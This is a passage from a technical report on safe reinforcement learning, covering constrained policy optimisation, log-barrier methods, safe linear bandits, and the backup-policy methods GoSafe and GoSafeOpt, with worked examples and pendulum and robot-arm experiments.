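Some pairs outside the final zone may be safe, but the learner can't rule out that they lead somewhere unsafe. The largest feasible zone may also be split into several pieces. Yang and colleagues expect a learner that expands its zone through the boundary to end up with only the piece it started in. As with SafeOpt, exploring another piece would require a second safe seed.

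## Gradient methods, and problems where a safe start does reach the global optimum

SafeOpt and the exploration methods built on it keep track of every policy they can certify as safe and choose each trial from that set. This is not feasible for a neural network with thousands of parameters. Methods for such policies usually keep one policy and improve it in small steps, so they may stop at a stationary point. In some problems, though, neither stationary points nor a lack of information stops the learner, and it can reach the global safe optimum from a single safe policy.

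### Constrained policy optimisation

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) proposed an update rule for constrained Markov decision processes that works with neural networks. The expected total cost of policy a is c(a), with each step counting γ times as much as the one before. If C is the limit on this cost, the safety value is g(a) = C − c(a).

To choose the next policy a′, the learner would like to know c(a′), but its data come from runs of the current policy a. It therefore works with advantages. The cost advantage adv_c(s, u) is the extra cost to expect if the learner takes action u in state s and then goes back to following a, compared with following a from the start. The reward advantage adv_f(s, u) is defined in the same way. The update is

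maximise E[adv_f(s, u)] over a′

subject to c(a) + E[adv_c(s, u)]/(1 − γ) ≤ C and KL(a′, a) ≤ ρ.

The averages are over states the current policy visits and actions the new policy would take there. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Here it compares the two policies' action distributions, averaged over the visited states, and ρ limits how much the policy may change in one step.

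These averages are surrogates for the true performance and cost. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which builds on the method, notes that the reward surrogate has the same value and slope as the true objective at the current policy. The surrogates become less accurate further from that policy, because the new policy visits different states.

Suppose a robot makes two turns, goes left with probability p each time, and falls if it goes left twice. The cost is the probability of a fall, p². With p = 0.1, the cost is 0.01. For a new policy with p = 0.2, the surrogate adds 0.01 for changing the first turn alone and 0.01 for changing the second alone, which gives 0.03. The true cost is 0.04, because the surrogate leaves out the extra effect of changing both turns together. If the limit were 0.03, the learner could accept this policy even though it breaks the limit.

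Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on this error:

c(a′) ≤ C + √(2ρ) γα/(1 − γ)²,

where α is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. The bound can be very loose. If each step costs between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, no policy can cost more than 100 in total. With ρ = 0.01 and α = 0.1, the bound allows the new policy to exceed its limit by 140, so it rules out nothing.

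Achiam and colleagues also derive an update with an exact guarantee. It drops the limit ρ and adds to the estimated cost a penalty that grows with the policy change. When γ is close to 1, this penalty is so steep that the steps become tiny. In the same example, a policy whose cost is 10 below the limit could change by a divergence of at most about 0.00005, which is about 200 times smaller than 0.01. They therefore gave up the exact guarantee to allow longer steps.

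The practical algorithm also replaces the surrogates with linear approximations and estimates their slopes from a sample of episodes. If a policy is so far over the limit that no permitted step would bring it back, the next update only reduces cost, without regard to reward.

In simulation, Achiam and colleagues trained a point mass, a four-legged robot and a humanoid to run in circles while staying in a safe area. Their method kept the constrained cost close to its limit, and almost exactly at the limit for the point mass. A competing method that gradually adjusted a penalty usually met the limit by the end of training, but not throughout. Fixed penalties were hard to set. For the four-legged robot, a penalty weight of 1 led to very high costs, and a weight of 5 produced a policy that earned no reward.

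*Embedding Safety into RL* (2024), however, reports that in practice constrained policy optimisation tends to oscillate around the limit and overshoot it by a wide margin. This happens because the cost estimates are noisy and because the constraint has no effect on the update until the policy is close to the limit. The step can then follow the constraint's boundary, as *CSPO* (2026) describes, and any cost estimate that is slightly too low puts the policy over the limit.

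### How a small-step method gets stuck

A small-step method can get stuck even when every policy is safe. Suppose the robot can no longer fall. It earns 10 for going left twice, 0 for going left and then right, and 1 if its first turn is to the right. Its expected reward is

10p² + (1 − p).

The slope of this function is 20p − 1, which is negative for p below 0.05. A learner that starts at p = 0.03 therefore lowers p until it reaches 0, where the reward is 1, although always going left would earn 10. Kirschner and colleagues make the same point about local methods that use cautious steps and a penalty for violations.

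According to *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, such methods often lack a guarantee of optimality without assumptions about the states in which episodes begin. The robot example shows why such an assumption helps. If half of all episodes began just after a first left turn, the slope would be 10p + 4.5, which is positive everywhere, so the same small steps would lead to p = 1.

### Log barriers

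Constrained policy optimisation keeps its limit only approximately. Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, present a gradient method, LB-SGD, that meets the strict demand. With high probability, every policy it tries is safe. Written for maximisation and several safety values g_i, it replaces the constrained problem with a single function, the log barrier:

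B_η(a) = f(a) + η Σ_i log g_i(a).

The logarithm falls to minus infinity as any safety value approaches zero, so climbing this function keeps the learner away from the edge of the safe region. The number η sets how strong the effect is. The gradient is

∇B_η(a) = ∇f(a) + η Σ_i ∇g_i(a)/g_i(a),

and its second part grows as a safety value shrinks.

A long step could still jump over the barrier. Usmanova and colleagues prevent this with an upper limit M_i on how fast the gradient of g_i can change. Let θ_i be the slope of g_i in the direction of the step. If the length of the step is at most

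g_i(a) / (2|θ_i| + √(M_i g_i(a)))

for every i, no safety value can fall by more than half. The learner never knows the exact safety values and slopes, so it uses a lower confidence bound for each g_i and an upper one for each |θ_i|. A second limit on the step size keeps the climb stable.

For example, let g(a) = 1 − (a − 2)², so that policies from 1 to 3 are safe and M is 2. At a = 2, the slope is zero and the rule allows a step of up to 0.71, which halves the safety value. At a = 2.8, where the safety value is 0.36, the longest step allowed is 0.089. If performance is f(a) = a, the barrier peaks at 2.905 for η = 0.1 and at 2.990 for η = 0.01. The learner approaches the best safe policy, at 3, only as η shrinks.

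The rule also guarantees that every policy on the straight line between two successive policies is safe, because any shorter step in the same direction meets the same condition. The learner therefore never leaves the safe region where it starts.

What it reaches within that region depends on the shape of the functions. In general, Usmanova and colleagues guarantee an approximate stationary point. This is a safe policy a for which there are weights λ_i ≥ 0 with

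‖∇f(a) + Σ_i λ_i ∇g_i(a)‖ ≤ ε and λ_i g_i(a) ≤ ε for every i.

The second condition allows a large weight only for a constraint that the policy almost breaks. The first condition then means that any small change that would noticeably improve performance also pushes the policy toward breaking such a constraint. Every local optimum in the region meets these conditions, including those worse than the global optimum.

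If the objective f and all the safety values g_i are concave, meaning that they never curve upwards, the method is guaranteed to return a policy that performs within ε of the global safe optimum. Every policy between two safe ones is then also safe, so there can't be a second, separate safe region, and f has no lower peaks where the method could get stuck.

To use the method, an engineer needs valid limits M_i, limits on the slopes, and a starting policy with a known safety margin. In the general case, the engineer also has to assume that at every point near the edge of the safe region, some direction leads away from all the nearby constraints at once.

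If the learner measures only values and must estimate gradients from nearby trials, the number of trials grows as d²/ε⁷ for d parameters, or d²/ε⁶ in the concave case. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the bound by four, whereas SafeOpt's bound can grow exponentially. Halving ε for greater accuracy multiplies the general bound by 128. Most of the trials go into reducing noise, because calculating the barrier's gradient involves dividing by the safety value. That value is small near the edge, so even a small measurement error there has a large effect.

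Even without constraints, any method needs at least about 1/ε⁴ gradient measurements to find a stationary point, so Usmanova and colleagues attribute the additional factor of 1/ε³ to safety. They know of no lower bound for the concave problem with unknown constraints, so a better method might need fewer trials.

### Why average costs make the problem linear

The objective and safety values are rarely concave in a controller's parameters. In a finite constrained Markov decision process, however, a change of variables makes the problem linear, which is a stronger property than concavity.

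Describe a policy by how often it does each thing. Let q_h(s, u) be the probability that, at step h of an episode, the policy is in state s and takes action u. If r_h and c_h are the reward and cost of each state and action, the policy's expected totals are

f = Σ q_h(s, u) r_h(s, u) and c = Σ q_h(s, u) c_h(s, u).

Both are linear in the state-action frequencies q. The frequencies must also be consistent with each other, because the probability of being in state s′ at the next step has to equal the total probability of moving there:

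Σ_u q_{h+1}(s′, u) = Σ_{s,u} P_h(s′ | s, u) q_h(s, u),

where P_h gives the chance of each move. This condition is linear too. A limit on expected cost therefore leaves a convex set of frequencies with flat sides, which has no gaps, and a linear objective has no inferior local peaks on such a set.

The learner can mix two policies by choosing one at random before each episode. The expected reward and cost of the mixture lie on a straight line between those of the two policies. The robot that got stuck at p = 0.03 had an expected reward of about 0.98. If it follows "always go left" in one episode out of ten and its old policy in the rest, it earns about 1.88. The expected reward rises steadily to 10 as it follows the new policy more often, so there is no dip to cross. The small-step method faced a dip because it could only change p.

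Mixing also lets the learner try a policy about which it knows nothing. Suppose a baseline policy has an expected cost of 0.1, the limit is 0.2, and no episode can cost more than 1. If the learner runs the unknown policy with probability p and the baseline otherwise, the expected cost is at most

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 + 0.9p = 0.1 + 0.9p.

This stays within 0.2 as long as p is at most 1/9, so the learner can run the unknown policy in one episode in nine. Once the data show that the policy's cost is at most 0.5, the learner can raise the share to 1/4. If the data show a cost of at most 0.2, it can use the policy in every episode.

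The argument about two worlds with the same data doesn't apply here, because it depends on safe trials giving no information about the better policy. This mixture is safe and provides data on the unknown policy in a ninth of all episodes. The baseline's cost must be below the limit, however. With a baseline cost of 0.19, the share falls to one episode in 81, and at exactly 0.2 it falls to zero.

### Learning within an average limit

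*DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) turns this into a full learning algorithm for problems where the learner knows neither the transition probabilities nor the costs. The algorithm starts with a baseline policy whose known expected cost is below the limit by a margin ξ.

For the first K₀ episodes, the learner runs only the baseline. Before each later episode, it solves a linear programme over the frequencies. It adds an allowance to every estimated cost so that the chosen policy stays within the limit despite errors in the estimates. The allowance shrinks roughly as 1/√n after n visits to a state and action. The learner estimates rewards optimistically, which favours actions it has rarely tried, and assumes the most favourable moves between states that fit the data.

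In the opening phase, the learner estimates the baseline's cost precisely enough to leave part of the margin free. From then on, the linear programme always has a solution, and the learner can use that part of the margin to try other actions. The extra reward for rarely tried actions is proportional to 1/ξ. It has to be large when the margin is small, because the learner can then mix in only a little of a promising policy.

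Bura and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 5δ, the policy in every episode has an expected cost within the limit. With the same probability, the total regret over K episodes is at most about

SH³√(AK)/ξ,

apart from logarithmic factors, for S states, A actions and H steps per episode. Regret here compares the learner with the best policy that meets the limit anywhere in the problem. Since it grows only with √K, the average loss per episode tends to zero. None of the earlier guarantees, which stopped at the reachable set, promised this.

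A smaller margin slows learning, since halving ξ doubles this bound and quadruples the opening phase, which lasts about S²AH⁴/ξ² episodes. In one of the paper's test problems, a wireless station sends video packets to a device, and the learner tries to keep the device's buffer from running empty. The station may use its fast service in at most half of the ten steps on average. With 21 buffer levels, two actions and a baseline that uses a fifth of the allowance, the formula gives about 550,000 episodes before the learner tries anything new, leaving out constants and logarithms. In the simulations, the algorithm never violated the average limit and got past its opening phase sooner than an earlier method with the same kind of guarantee.

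Later papers improve on this result:

- *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reduces the main term by a factor of √H, still with no violations.
- Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, extend the approach to problems with very many states, provided that rewards, costs and moves are linear in d known features. Their regret is about √(d⁵H⁸K)/ξ, whatever the number of states.
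- *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) deals with small margins. The learner first finds a baseline with a larger margin, and it keeps every episode within the limit while it does so.

Some papers use similar words for weaker guarantees. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026), "zero violation" describes the policy the algorithm finally returns, and earlier episodes may break the limit. The method in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) keeps total violation nearly constant however long the run lasts, but its regret grows as T^(5/6). Over a million episodes, that is 100 times √T, ignoring constants.

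### When one costly episode is the failure

An average limit suits the wireless station, which can safely use the fast service seven times in one episode if it uses it three times in another, but it doesn't suit a robot that can fall. If an episode counts as 1 when the robot falls and 0 otherwise, an average limit of 0.2 permits about ten falls in 50 episodes. In the mixing example, the robot falls in a tenth of episodes even under the baseline policy, and it may fall in every episode where the learner runs the unknown policy.

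Suppose instead that the baseline never fails, and that the engineer accepts a 5% chance of any failure in 50 episodes. If the unknown policy might fail every time, the learner can choose it with a probability of at most about 0.001 per episode. In 95% of runs it would never try the policy. This matches the limit from the two-world argument, so mixing no longer helps the learner.

Kitamura and colleagues defend limits on a whole episode with the example of a drone, which can use a lot of energy briefly but must not empty its battery. However, a limit on the expected total energy use doesn't guarantee that the battery will last through any given episode.

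Zuo, Stradi and Xue (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, require every step to be safe, so a safe step can't offset an unsafe one. Their learner commits some violations while it finds out which actions are unsafe. Their general bound on total violation grows with √K, but a second bound grows more slowly when safe and unsafe actions are clearly different.

### Linear safety functions

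A linear structure can also help under stricter demands if the safety value is linear in the policy itself. In a safe linear bandit, each trial uses a vector a of length at most 1, and

f(a) = θ_f · a and g(a) = θ_g · a − b.

The learner knows the threshold b but not the vectors θ_f and θ_g. It also knows one safe action a₀ with a margin of at least ξ, so that g(a₀) ≥ ξ. If θ_g has length at most 1, every action within a distance ξ of a₀ is safe. Trials in this ball are enough to estimate θ_g in every direction the learner can vary the action, and θ_g determines the safety of all actions, including those far from a₀.

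The accuracy of such an estimate depends on the size of the ball. With a margin of 0.1, trials at a distance of 0.1 on either side of a₀, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the predicted change in safety at a distance of 1 has an error of about 0.1 after 100 trials. With a margin of 0.01, the same accuracy takes 10,000 trials. The error grows only in proportion to distance, whereas predictions with the squared-exponential kernel became almost useless a few length scales away.

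If the available actions fall into separate groups, the learner can therefore certify an action in a distant group as safe and take it without trying anything in between.

Kitamura and colleagues analyse one algorithm for this problem. The learner runs its known safe policy while its uncertainty about that policy's safety is greater than ξ/2. Otherwise, it picks the policy that could perform best among those it can show to be safe. The number of times it runs the known policy grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

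Their proof uses mixing again. If the learner is uncertain by w₀ about the safety of its known policy and by w* about that of the best one, a mixture is certifiably safe when the best policy's share is at most

(ξ − w₀)/(ξ − w₀ + w*).

With ξ = 0.1, w₀ = 0.02 and w* = 0.72, this share is 10%. Once w* has fallen to 0.08, it is 50%.

In this version, the limit applies to the average over randomly chosen actions, so a single action may still be unsafe. If the set of actions is convex, the learner can avoid this by playing the average action, which has the same expected reward and safety value.

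With the noise level and the lengths of θ_f and θ_g limited to 1, the regret over K rounds is about

d²/ξ² + √(d³K)/ξ,

apart from logarithmic factors. Both terms get worse as the margin shrinks. Halving ξ doubles the second term, which dominates in long runs, and quadruples the first. Part of this is unavoidable, because Kitamura and colleagues cite a lower bound that also contains 1/ξ². They leave open whether a better method could remove the factor 1/ξ from the term that grows with √K.

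With no margin at all, the bound promises nothing, and the learner may be stuck at its seed, as in Sridharan and Yoo's example.

These results extend to any safety function that is a weighted sum of a fixed, finite number of known features, such as a polynomial. Losalka and Scarlett (2023) point out in *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* that they do not extend to the Matérn kernel, a common choice for less smooth functions. These functions can be zero throughout the seed and have both safe and unsafe bumps outside it, so the two-world argument applies again.

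### Safety that depends on one variable in a known direction

Losalka and Scarlett instead assume that the engineer knows the direction in which one variable affects the quantity to be limited. They split the policy into this variable, s, which lies between 0 and 1, and the remaining variables, x. The quantity to be limited, F(s, x), never falls when s rises, and a policy is safe if F(s, x) ≤ h. In the notation used so far, g(s, x) = h − F(s, x). They also assume that s = 0 is safe for every x. In their pendulum example, x is the starting angle and s is the strength of an initial push. The pendulum must not swing past the upright position, and without a push it never gets that far.

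For each x, the safe values of s then form a single interval that starts at 0. The learner can go to any x at s = 0 without risk and increase s from there. Safe regions may look separate at a fixed s above zero, but each contains policies the learner knew were safe from the start. The drug-dosing problem of Wang and colleagues had the same structure, with the dose as s and the choice of drug as x.

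Losalka and Scarlett's algorithm, M-SafeUCB, finds the highest s it can currently certify for each x using the Gaussian process, then tries the candidate with the widest confidence interval. They explain that picking the highest upper bound, as Safe-UCB does, would keep the learner in a small range of x. Choosing the widest interval takes it across the whole range.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner finds the safe boundary for every x after T trials, to within an accuracy of

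ε = 2β_T^(1/2) √(8γ_T/T).

Here β_T^(1/2) is the confidence multiplier again, and γ_T is the most information that T measurements can provide. The learner doesn't need a Lipschitz constant. For ε = 0.1, the required T/(β_Tγ_T) is 3,200, regardless of the number of candidate policies. SafeOpt's condition gave about 35,000 for 200 candidates.

Part of this difference comes from slack in SafeOpt's analysis. Losalka and Scarlett describe a simple alternative that measures every certified policy until its value is known to within ε/2, expands the certified set using the Lipschitz constant, and repeats. Its guarantee is already better than SafeOpt's because it doesn't include the factor βγ. In their experiments, SafeOpt could take more than ten times as much computing as M-SafeUCB, even when given a nearly exact Lipschitz constant.

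Whether the learner reaches the global safe optimum depends on the objective. Losalka and Scarlett measure regret by how far F stays below its limit, so any policy exactly at the limit is optimal for them. With a different objective, the learner can search everything it has certified, which includes the global safe optimum if the safety value there is greater than ε. If the optimum lies closer to the limit, the learner may have to use a smaller s at the same x. The loss is small when F rises steeply near the limit, but it can be large when F is nearly flat there, because a small error in F then corresponds to a large difference in s.

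The guarantee also needs a valid RKHS norm bound B and a variable s that moves safety in only one direction as it increases, which a feedback gain often doesn't do. The system described earlier is stable for gains between 0.2 and 1 and again above 2. It breaks both assumptions about s, because it is unstable at a gain of zero and becomes safe twice as the gain rises.

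## Testing uncertain policies with a backup policy ready

Real trials take time. A pendulum needs a moment to fall, and a robot arm has to travel some distance before it can hit a wall. The learner can measure the machine's state many times a second during a trial and, if things start to go wrong, switch to a backup policy known to be safe from the current state. The two-world argument leaves out this option because it assumes that the learner, having picked a policy, can only wait for the outcome.

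In the earlier example, the learner could then try the policy at a = 7. If that policy is safe, the trial may finish, which would give the learner a certified policy on the far side of the gap. SafeOpt could then continue from there as usual. However, the learner needs a backup policy for every state that the trial passes through.

### Searching policies and states together

In *GoSafe*, Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021) trace SafeOpt's limit to two simplifications. SafeOpt treats safety as a property of the policy alone, although the same policy may be safe from one starting state and unsafe from another. It also treats failure as instantaneous, which leaves no time to intervene.

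GoSafe, their algorithm, therefore works with pairs of a policy and a starting state. Let ḡ(x) be the safety value at a single moment, such as the distance to an obstacle when the machine is in state x. The safety value of policy a from state x is the lowest value along the trajectory that follows:

g(a, x) = min over t ≥ 0 of ḡ(x(t)), with x(0) = x.

A certified pair (a, x) certifies another pair (a′, x′) if

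l_n(a, x) − L_a‖a − a′‖ − L_x(‖x − x′‖ + μ) ≥ 0.

Here L_a and L_x limit how fast g changes with the policy and with the state. The algorithm puts a grid over the states, and μ is the largest distance from any state to its nearest grid point.

In each round, GoSafe runs the first of three stages that still has something to do:

1. Run SafeOpt over the policies, always starting from the usual state x₀.
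2. Explore pairs, so that trials may also begin in other states. The only aim here is to certify more pairs.
3. Try policies from anywhere in the policy space, starting in a state for which the learner already has a certified policy. If the trial reaches the border of the states that certified policies cover, switch to one of those policies.

Exploring pairs of controller parameters and starting states can cross some gaps without any interrupted trials. Suppose a pendulum controller recovers from a tilt of 10 degrees with a gain of 1 or 3, but not with a gain of 2. From a tilt of 1 degree, every gain from 1 to 3 works. The learner can lower the starting tilt to 1 degree, raise the gain from 1 to 3, and then raise the tilt again, moving in small steps and using each one to certify the next.

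The second stage mainly prepares for the third. Baumann and colleagues note that without it, the learner would have to interrupt many global trials because it would have backup policies for too few states. An interruption doesn't prove that a policy is unsafe. When the set of states with backup policies grows, GoSafe checks whether it would still stop each interrupted policy in the same place. If it wouldn't, the policy becomes available for another trial.

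Under the usual assumptions, Baumann and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, no trial fails and the learner comes within ε of the best policy it can reach through the three stages. That policy is the global safe optimum if the optimum's trajectory from x₀ never touches the border of the largest region of states that the learner could cover. Otherwise, the learner may interrupt the global optimum every time it tries it.

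The joint search soon becomes too large. With ten grid values per state variable, two variables give 100 states and six give a million. Combining those million states with 1,000 candidate policies gives a billion pairs of policy and state. Sukhija and colleagues consider more than three state variables already difficult for GoSafe. The second stage also has to start real trials from the states it selects, so there must be a way to put the machine into them.

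### Collecting backups from ordinary trials

GoSafeOpt, the successor that Sukhija and colleagues published in 2023, doesn't search the state space at all. It relies on a simple fact about safe trials. If policy a keeps the machine safe throughout a trial, it is also safe from every state x_s along the way:

g(a, x_s) ≥ g(a, x₀).

The lowest safety value over the rest of a trajectory can't be below the lowest value over the whole trajectory. The learner can therefore store each visited state with the policy a that was running, and the certified lower bound l_n(a) holds for all of these states. A four-second trial with 250 measurements per second records 1,000 states for which a is a backup policy. Adding state variables makes computing distances between states slightly slower, but it doesn't create a larger grid to explore.

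The algorithm works as follows:

1. **Explore locally.** Run SafeOpt on the certified set and store every visited state with its policy. Continue until the relevant confidence intervals are narrower than ε and the set has stopped growing.
2. **Try a policy outside the certified set.** Choose the one with the widest confidence interval for safety, leaving out policies on the list of interrupted ones. During the trial, apply a switching rule at every measurement.
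3. **If the trial ends without a switch,** certify the policy, store the states it visited, and explore locally around it.
4. **If the rule calls for a switch,** complete the trial with a backup policy. Put the interrupted policy on the list, along with the state in which the switch happened.
5. **Re-test the list.** As the learner gains backups, apply the switching rule again to the recorded states. This takes a calculation rather than a trial. If the rule no longer calls for a switch in that state, take the policy off the list so that the learner can try it again.

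The search ends when every policy is either certified or on the list, and the certified set has stopped growing. The learner then returns the certified policy with the highest lower bound on performance.

Re-testing lets the learner discover several regions in turn. Suppose it interrupts policy C because it has no backup for a fast turn. Later it discovers policy B and explores locally around it, running trials that include similar turns. The states stored from those trials may then let C run to the end.

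However, the global trials are not well directed. In the published algorithm, an interrupted trial adds nothing to the Gaussian process, so the intervals of similar policies stay as wide as before. Far from the certified set, nearly all intervals have the same width, and choosing the widest is close to choosing at random. The learner then needs about 20 global trials to find a policy that passes if one in 20 of the remaining policies would, and about 1,000 if one in 1,000 would. Baumann and colleagues entered zero for both the reward and the safety value of each interrupted policy in their experiments. This steers the search away from similar policies, but the zeros aren't measurements, and they may also make the learner avoid safe policies.

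### The switching rule

Let m be the furthest that the state can move between two measurements. In state x, the trial may continue only if the learner has stored a policy a_s and a state x_s with

l_n(a_s) ≥ L_x(‖x − x_s‖ + m).

Otherwise, it switches to the stored policy with the largest remaining margin, l_n(a_s) − L_x‖x − x_s‖.

Suppose a stored policy has a certified margin of 0.5, L_x is 2, and the state can move by at most 0.1 between measurements. The rule then requires

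0.5 ≥ 2(‖x − x_s‖ + 0.1),

so the trial may continue only within a distance of 0.15 from the stored state.

If the state is 0.12 away, the trial continues. At the next measurement it can be at most 0.22 away, where the backup policy still has a guaranteed margin of 0.5 − 0.44 = 0.06. If the learner then measures a distance of 0.20, continuing would require a margin of 0.6, which is more than 0.5. The learner therefore switches to the backup policy, which has a guaranteed margin of 0.10.

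The proof of safety follows the same steps. As long as the rule allows the trial to continue, some backup policy will still be safe at the next measurement, whatever the policy on trial does in the meantime. The safety value also can't fall below zero between the two measurements, because the rule keeps a margin of L_x·m. If the trial ends without a switch, both guarantees hold for every interval, so the whole trial was safe and the learner can certify the policy.

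Sukhija and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial in the run is safe, including the interrupted ones. This guarantee meets the strict requirement from the beginning of the report, even though the method runs trials outside the certified set.

More frequent measurements let the trial go farther from stored states. If m falls to 0.05, the permitted distance in the example rises from 0.15 to 0.20. If m is 0.25, the distance falls to zero, and a global trial has to pass exactly through stored states to continue.

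The stored policy's margin matters just as much. With m = 0.1, a policy with a certified margin below 0.2 can't support a global trial, even in the states it has visited. A newly discovered policy usually has this problem, because passing a trial shows only that its safety value is at least zero. The learner has to measure the policy's margin more accurately before trials may continue in the new states.

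The permitted distance must also allow for errors in the measured state. If each measurement may be off by 0.01, the distance between the current state and the stored state can be off by 0.02. Adding 0.02 to m reduces the permitted distance in the example to 0.13.

### When the global optimum is discoverable

GoSafeOpt's optimality theorem covers runs in which the global safe optimum a* is "discoverable" at some point. In those runs, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner returns a policy within ε of a* after a finite number of trials. A policy is discoverable once the certified set contains policies from which SafeOpt's reachability operator leads to it. SafeOpt must start with such policies, but GoSafeOpt may add them later through global trials.

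Put this way, the theorem says only that the learner will find the optimum once it has certified a suitable policy in the same region. Sukhija and colleagues also give a condition under which a global trial provides one. There must be a policy b such that a* lies in the reachable set of b, and every measured state x on b's trajectory satisfies

‖x − x_s‖ ≤ l_n(a_s)/L_x − m

for some stored policy a_s and state x_s. The optimum itself may therefore fail the switching rule, as long as another policy in its region passes.

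Whether a suitable backup policy exists depends more on how policies behave than on how far apart their parameters are. For example, a robot arm might follow its path safely with low or high stiffness but vibrate into the wall with medium stiffness. The soft and stiff controllers have quite different parameters, yet they move the arm through almost the same positions at almost the same speeds. The soft controller can therefore serve as the backup, using the states stored with it, while the stiff one is tested.

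Suppose a delivery robot has to get round a building. Its seed policy passes on the left, and the best policy takes a shorter, equally safe route on the right. Any policy that goes right will soon leave the states for which the learner has backups, so the learner interrupts it. If all certified policies go left, the learner never stores backups for states on the right, and it interrupts the same policies again when it re-tests them. GoSafeOpt then ends with the best policy that goes left.

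Sukhija and colleagues argue that the condition holds in many practical cases because optimal policies and other safe policies tend to visit similar states. This is plausible for a controller that has to follow a fixed path, but less so when there are several different ways to do the task.

Part of this limit comes from how GoSafeOpt collects its backups. GoSafe's second stage could start trials a little to the right of the covered states and gradually move along the other route. GoSafeOpt omits this active search so that it can handle more state variables. Sukhija and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches in future work.

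Even a combined method would fail on a manoeuvre that the machine can't break off. Suppose a legged robot can reach its goal faster by jumping over a ditch. Once it is in the air, no change of policy can prevent a fall if the jump is too short. The two-world argument then applies, because until take-off the learner gets the same data whether the jump will succeed or not. If the learner must have a certified backup at every moment, it can never try the jump, even if the jump is safe.

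The backup policy only has to keep the machine safe. It does not have to bring the machine back to where it was, as returnability would require, because the next trial begins again at x₀.

### What the switching rule assumes

The state has to be Markov, meaning it contains everything about the past that affects the future. The position of an arm's hand is not enough, because a hand five centimetres from the wall may be moving towards or away from it. Sukhija and colleagues describe their arm by six numbers, the position and velocity of its hand. But an arm with seven joints can hold its hand in the same place with different joint angles, and these angles affect how the arm responds to a force, so the six numbers are only approximately Markov. For a simulated task with adjustable speed along the path, they added progress along the path as a seventh state variable.

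The movement limit m has to hold for every action a policy on trial might take. Sukhija and colleagues suggest estimating it from a simulator, a physical model or controlled experiments, for example with the seed policy. But a seed policy that barely moves the machine would give too low a value, because the learner will apply the limit to much more aggressive policies. The known top speed and force of the motors would be a better basis for the estimate.

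L_x also needs more care than its counterpart for policies, because it limits how much a small change in the starting state can alter the worst moment of the trajectory that follows. Suppose a weak motor can bring a pendulum back upright from a tilt of up to 20 degrees, and a tilt of 90 degrees counts as a failure. The pendulum recovers from 19 degrees with 71 degrees to spare, but falls from 21. The safety value jumps at 20 degrees, so no finite L_x is valid there. An engineer who assumed L_x = 1 could conclude that the state stored at 19 degrees covers tilts far beyond 20.

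The definition of g covers all future time, but a real trial has a finite length. If the learner stores a state from the last tenth of a second of a trial, it has observed the policy keeping the machine safe from that state for only a tenth of a second. This is harmless if the machine has come to rest by then. If the machine is still moving, the policy might fail shortly afterwards, and a later trial that switches to it early on could reach that failure.

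Finally, the rule works only if safety depends on the worst moment of a trajectory, such as the closest it comes to a wall, and not on a total that builds up over the trajectory. Suppose total wear in a trial must not exceed 10 units. If the trial has caused 6 units when the learner switches to a backup policy that causes another 5, each part is within the limit, but the total is 11.

### Tests on a pendulum

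Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a real Furuta pendulum. The learner tuned two controller gains, each between 0 and 1, to keep the pole upright. A trial failed if the pole or the rotating arm turned more than 90 degrees from its central position. The experiment began with 20 trials of ordinary SafeOpt, then ran 100 trials that explored other starting states, and then ran global trials.

The learner interrupted most of the global trials, but it eventually found a second safe area with a slightly better controller. The pole did not fall in any run.

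Baumann and colleagues conclude that SafeOpt would have stayed in the first area, but their twenty trials don't show that it had reached the edge of its region. Their model used a length scale of 0.01 for the gains, so a trial gave almost no information about gains that differed by 0.03, and twenty trials could cover only a small part of the range. The interrupted trials between the two safe areas don't show that the policies there were unsafe either, because, as Baumann and colleagues say, an interrupted policy might have been safe.

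They also ran expected improvement with constraints (EIC), which discourages unsafe trials but doesn't rule them out. EIC found a similarly good controller after 28 trials in one run and 18 in another, but had 10 and 7 failures respectively. GoSafe needed more than 120 trials and had none. Part of the difference in speed is due to EIC's length scale, which was ten times longer than GoSafe's so that EIC would explore faster.

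### Tests on a robot arm

Sukhija and colleagues tested GoSafeOpt on a seven-joint robot arm, twice in simulation and once on the real robot. They compared it with SafeOpt, or with its particle-swarm version when there were three or more parameters.

| Task | Parameters | State variables | Runs and trials | Separate safe region | Safe trials, GoSafeOpt | Safe trials, SafeOpt or swarm version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
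| Simulated reaching | 2 | 6 | 20 runs of 200 | Found by grid search | 99.9% | 100% |
| Simulated path following | 4 | 7 | 20 runs of 200 | Not shown | 100% | 100% |
| Real path following | 3 | 6 | 3 runs of 50 | Not shown | 100% | 100% |

The simulated reaching task gives the clearest evidence that the method can cross a gap between safe regions. The arm had to reach a target quickly without using too much force, and the two parameters set the balance between accuracy and effort. Because failures in a simulation do no harm, Sukhija and colleagues could run a grid search over the policies, and they found a separate safe region. GoSafeOpt also found that region and came within 0.007 of the best performance in the grid search, well inside their chosen accuracy of 0.1. SafeOpt hardly improved on its starting policy, which was already close to the best in its region.

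A rate of 99.9% over 4,000 trials means about four failures. They happened during GoSafeOpt's local exploration, not its global trials, so the switching rule did not cause them. Sukhija and colleagues expect that SafeOpt would have failed similarly had it started in the new region. That is reasonable, but a learner that crosses a gap takes on a risk that SafeOpt avoided by staying in its first region. Model settings that suit the first region may be too optimistic in the second.

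In the simulated path-following task, the arm had to move along a curve as fast as possible without straying too far from it. GoSafeOpt did considerably better than the swarm version of SafeOpt. As mentioned at the beginning of the report, it also performed about as well as EIC but without the failures.

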